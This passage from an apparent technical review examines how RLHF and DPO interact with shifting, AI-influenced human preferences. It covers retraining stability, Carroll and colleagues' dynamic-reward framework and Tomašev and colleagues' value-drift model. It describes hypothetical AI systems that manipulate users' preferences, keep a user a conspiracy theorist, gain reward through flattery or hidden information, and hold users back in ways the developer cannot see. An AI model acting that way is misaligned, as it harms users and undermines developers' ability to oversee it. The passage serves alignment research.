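| Train once, on labels collected when A's share was 60% | 64.6% | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Retrain on fresh labels until nothing changes, starting from 60% | 92.9% | 2.58 | 1.96 |
| The same, starting from 40% | 7.1% | −2.58 | −0.62 |
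| Maximize reward with the influence counted | 99.99% | 3.00 | 2.31 |

Training a policy only once optimizes it for a fixed reward. The reward gap estimated from the labels is 0.6, so the optimal policy gives A 64.6% of the time. Deploying that policy widens the gap to 0.87 as people get used to it, so the policy is no longer optimal.

Retraining repeats this step with new labels until the policy is optimal for the preferences it produces, which happens when it chooses A either 92.9% or 7.1% of the time. In both cases, the share of labels favouring A equals the policy's share, so the developer sees a model that matches its users perfectly. A share of exactly 50% would also reproduce itself, but any small deviation grows. Since the reference policy starts at 50%, sampling error in the first batch of labels could decide which response users end up preferring.

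*Performative Prediction* (2020) calls such outcomes performatively stable. A prediction is "performative" if it affects what it predicts. The paper proves that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to policies that change both the reward and the environment, and shows that retraining with a regularized objective converges when these changes are smooth.

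A strong KL penalty weakens the feedback. At β = 2, retraining in the example always returns to 50%. Retraining can also fail to converge. If people tire of what they see, so that A's reward is 3 − 6p, retraining at β = 1 ends up alternating between 92.9% and 7.1%, because each new model is fitted to the preferences users formed under the previous one.

People may also adjust slowly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models an environment that depends on its own past as well as on the deployed policy. If A's reward moves only halfway to its new value in each round, retraining reaches the same stable points, but near them it closes about 30% of the remaining distance per round instead of 61%. The labels then change a little each time, as they would if something other than the policy caused the preference drift. A developer who responds by giving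 old labels less weight speeds up the feedback.

The iterated RLHF experiments of Wolf and colleagues could not show such feedback, because their simulated labellers had fixed preferences.

When the objective includes the policy's influence on preferences, A's share rises above 99.9% from any starting point, because giving A more often also makes each A more rewarding. This policy is not stable under retraining, since only 95.3% of labels favour A once people have adjusted to it. A stronger penalty lowers A's share only slightly. At β = 2, the optimal share under this objective is still 98.8%, whereas retraining settles at 50%.

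*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes stable policies as suboptimal and looks for an algorithm that reaches the true maximum reward. That goal is sensible for a reward like profit, but when the reward measures how well a policy satisfies people's preferences, the policy that maximizes it may do so by making those preferences easier to satisfy.

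### Why comparisons cannot measure the benefit of influence

Preference labels do not contain enough information to find that maximum. Suppose A's reward is always 0 and B's is 3 − 6p. The gap between them is still 6p − 3 at every p, so the labels and both stable points stay the same. But the influence-counting optimum now gives B 99.99% of the time. The stable points also swap scores, so the one at 7.1% becomes the better one.

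Comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant. If the reward is fixed, this constant doesn't affect which policy is best. If preferences depend on the policy, the constant can differ between policies and determine which one is best. A developer could deploy different policies to separate groups of users to learn how the difference in reward between responses A and B changes with how often the policy produces A. But further comparisons would not show whether people had come to like A more or B less.

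### Dynamic-reward decision processes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the same problem over many steps. Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, the state of the world changes and a fixed function gives a reward. Their dynamic-reward version, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

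- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that an action leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to a step.

A person in one cognitive state can judge what happens when they are in another. In the main example, an AI can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

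| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Reward according to Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Reward according to Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best according to both versions of Bob, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. To define an optimum, someone has to choose which version judges each step. Two simple choices are the real-time reward, which uses Bob's cognitive state at that step, and the initial reward, which uses the state he started in:

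real-time: Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

initial: Σ_t R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Over ten steps, they give the following totals.

| Objective | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward, Bob starts in his natural state | 100 | 800 |
| Initial reward, Bob starts in his natural state | 100 | −1,000 |
| Initial reward, Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist | −1,000 | 1,000 |

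Under the real-time reward, the AI accepts a loss of 100 on the first step to gain 100 on each later one, which is a net gain over three or more steps. The initial reward protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one, and if he recovers, it converts him back against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Periodic retraining may not end the lock-in, because if the AI has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same. The stable points in the two-response example work the same way.

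Maximizing the initial reward can even lead the AI to change someone's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it if he became one. An AI that maximizes his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would then rate each step at −10.

Real-time reward can also favour influence that the person never prefers. Suppose a person in one cognitive state assigns a reward of 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, and in another state assigns 25 and 20. They prefer inaction by 5 in both states, but the real-time objective favours influence on every step except the last, because influence moves them to the state where both rewards are higher. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the two states would produce the same label probabilities.

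### Which objective RLHF resembles

The answer depends on what counts as a step and on when people give their judgements. Carroll and colleagues distinguish several readings.

- If each token is a step, standard RLHF resembles a **final reward**, which judges every step by the person's cognitive state at the end. The labeller reads a whole response and then judges it, so a response that wins the labeller over along the way benefits from having done so. Flattery, an authoritative tone and hidden information can all pay off.
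- If each reply is a step, standard RLHF resembles a **myopic reward**, because training considers only the next reply and ignores later effects on the user.
- If a developer learns a reward model first and then optimizes it over long simulated conversations, the result resembles the initial reward.
- If users rate every reply during a conversation and training maximizes the total, it resembles the real-time reward.

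DPO uses the same kind of labels as standard RLHF, so the first two readings also apply to it. When preferences drift between labelling and deployment, the initial reward is the closest match, because both methods optimize for the preferences that produced the labels.

These matches rely on strong assumptions, such as that the state of the world reveals the person's cognitive state. Without them, the learned reward mixes the judgements of many people in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues expect this mixture to create incentives for influence too, because its weights have no principled basis.

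It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the longest predicted viewing session, and its developer keeps retraining the predictor on new data. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate predictions, this process converges to the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. A chatbot developer who trains on whether users return next week could therefore reward the model for influencing users, even though it optimizes one reply at a time.

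### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. For each one, the table shows what an optimal AI would do to Bob if he starts in his natural state and there are at least three steps, and to Derek if he starts with his ambition.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts at each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Shows conspiracy theories | Does nothing |
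| Final reward | The person at the end | Shows conspiracy theories | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Does nothing | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the AI | Does nothing | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | Does nothing | Does nothing |
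| Myopic reward | The person at that step, looking one step ahead | Does nothing | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version that the developer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. Among those policies, it selects one that no alternative can improve on for one version without being worse for another. This permits some influence on preferences. In one example, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and a teacher. All possible versions of Taylor agree that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

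Only the constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD reliably keep the system from influencing either man, and they do so by making it do nothing. In many settings, inaction is the only policy they allow, which would rule out a tutor or a therapy chatbot whose purpose is to change people. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

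Changing how far ahead the AI plans does not solve the problem. A two-step horizon would protect Bob under the real-time reward. But clickbait earns reward immediately and erodes trust later, so an AI with a short horizon would choose it because it would miss the damage that a longer horizon would let it detect.

These toy examples use chosen numbers, so they prove that each failure is possible but not that it is common. The comparison also assumes that the developer knows every possible reward function and what would happen if the AI did nothing, but a real developer knows neither.

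### Which changes should count

Carroll and colleagues open with an example in which Alice asks an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Either request could be the right one to follow, because the first was a considered plan and the second is what Alice wants now.

One argument for following later preferences is that people often change for good reasons. As Tomašev and colleagues recount, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform a person in ways they could not have foreseen, so an assistant tied to someone's present values may prevent such growth. Richard Pettigrew argues that a rational choice should weigh the values of past, present and future selves, but training on old labels gives the future self no weight.

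In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) question whether there is an original preference to protect. They review evidence that people form preferences by acting. The evidence also suggests that after a choice, people tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their first preference was weak. If so, labelling itself may change what labellers want. They also point out that schools and public health programmes change preferences deliberately, often with good reason.

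A later preference may instead result from fatigue, misinformation or pressure from the system that benefits from it. If a developer counts every new preference as legitimate, a model can succeed by manipulating people. The same problem arises when a third party judges a nudge, an attempt to steer someone's choice without forcing it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgement afterwards. Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have changed that judgement, and asks for the person's approval both before and after. ParetoUD generalizes this stricter test, so it is also cautious.

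No formula based on rewards alone can determine when an AI should influence someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would be glad of once she had energy. Her rewards are identical to Bob's. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any objective that depends only on rewards must treat them alike.

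The closed form and DPO provide even less basis for distinguishing careful reconsideration from manipulation. The closed form takes whatever reward the developer supplies, and in DPO a label has the same effect whichever of the two it reflects. Discounting labels by date cannot separate the two kinds either, because both may be recent.

Keswani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a study in which participants made repeated kidney-allocation choices. Some participants kept weighing many factors and kept changing their answers. If their views were still forming, a developer should ask more questions and wait. If they were thinking each case through afresh, the developer could use their current views and point out the inconsistencies to them. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons to find out which is true. The developer has to know why the answers changed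 before choosing a method, because giving recent labels more weight suits legitimate change, while a loss that tolerates noise suits random variation.

### Aligning to norms that keep changing

Kanwal and Tran propose judging an AI by how it influences people's preferences over time. Changes in preferences should be coherent, well-informed and endorsed on reflection. Manipulation should be limited, and people should keep their ability to act under uncertainty. They also separate short-term wants, practical goals, and identity and values. An assistant that satisfies more of Alice's cravings while weakening her commitment to her health would do well on short-term wants and badly on identity and values. A label that records one choice between two responses does not show which of these kinds of preference produced the choice.

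Tomašev and colleagues build on this idea with a mathematical model of whole populations. In its simplest form, one user has values V, an assistant has a model M of those values, and E stands for the values that would suit current social conditions. They change as follows:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

The user learns from the environment, E, at rate w, and the assistant learns from the user at rate λ. The assistant also pulls the user towards its own, slightly outdated model with strength α, which Tomašev and colleagues call alignment strength. If E moves at a steady speed, the user's values end up behind it by (α + λ)/(λw) times that speed. With their default values of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the lag is 20 time steps when the assistant has no influence on the user, 40 at the default α of 0.1, and 100 at α = 0.4.

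The user may not notice being held back, because the assistant's model is always 10 steps behind the user, whatever the value of α. An assistant that holds its user far back therefore seems as accurate as one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Any increase in α holds the user further back, so no constant positive value is best.

Their proposed remedy, adaptive alignment, lets α vary:

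dα/dt = −ηα‖V − E‖² + κ(α₀ − α).

The first term reduces α, the strength of the assistant's influence, while the user's values are far from those that suit the environment, and the second restores it to its normal level α₀ afterwards. In a simulated sudden change, a constant α of 0.8 kept the user stuck with obsolete values, but the adaptive rule let those values change. The rule worked better when the assistant also learned faster during the change, because otherwise M stayed near the old values and drew the user back to them once α recovered. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment could cause oscillations in practice.

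The rule requires knowing E, so someone has to make a normative judgment about which values suit the times. Under the model, a person who rightly resists a bad social trend would count as maladapted, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance can be a moral necessity. They also consider norms that depend on what people already value. In that case, an assistant that holds back changes in users' values also slows changes in the norms, so measuring a user's distance from current norms would understate the assistant's effect.

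A developer's nearest substitute for E is a set of fresh labels, but the deployed model has already influenced the labels its users give. Labels from people who have not used the model would show roughly how preferences are developing without it. If the two groups were similar before deployment and now disagree, the model may have caused the difference. The developer still has to judge whether the change was for the better.
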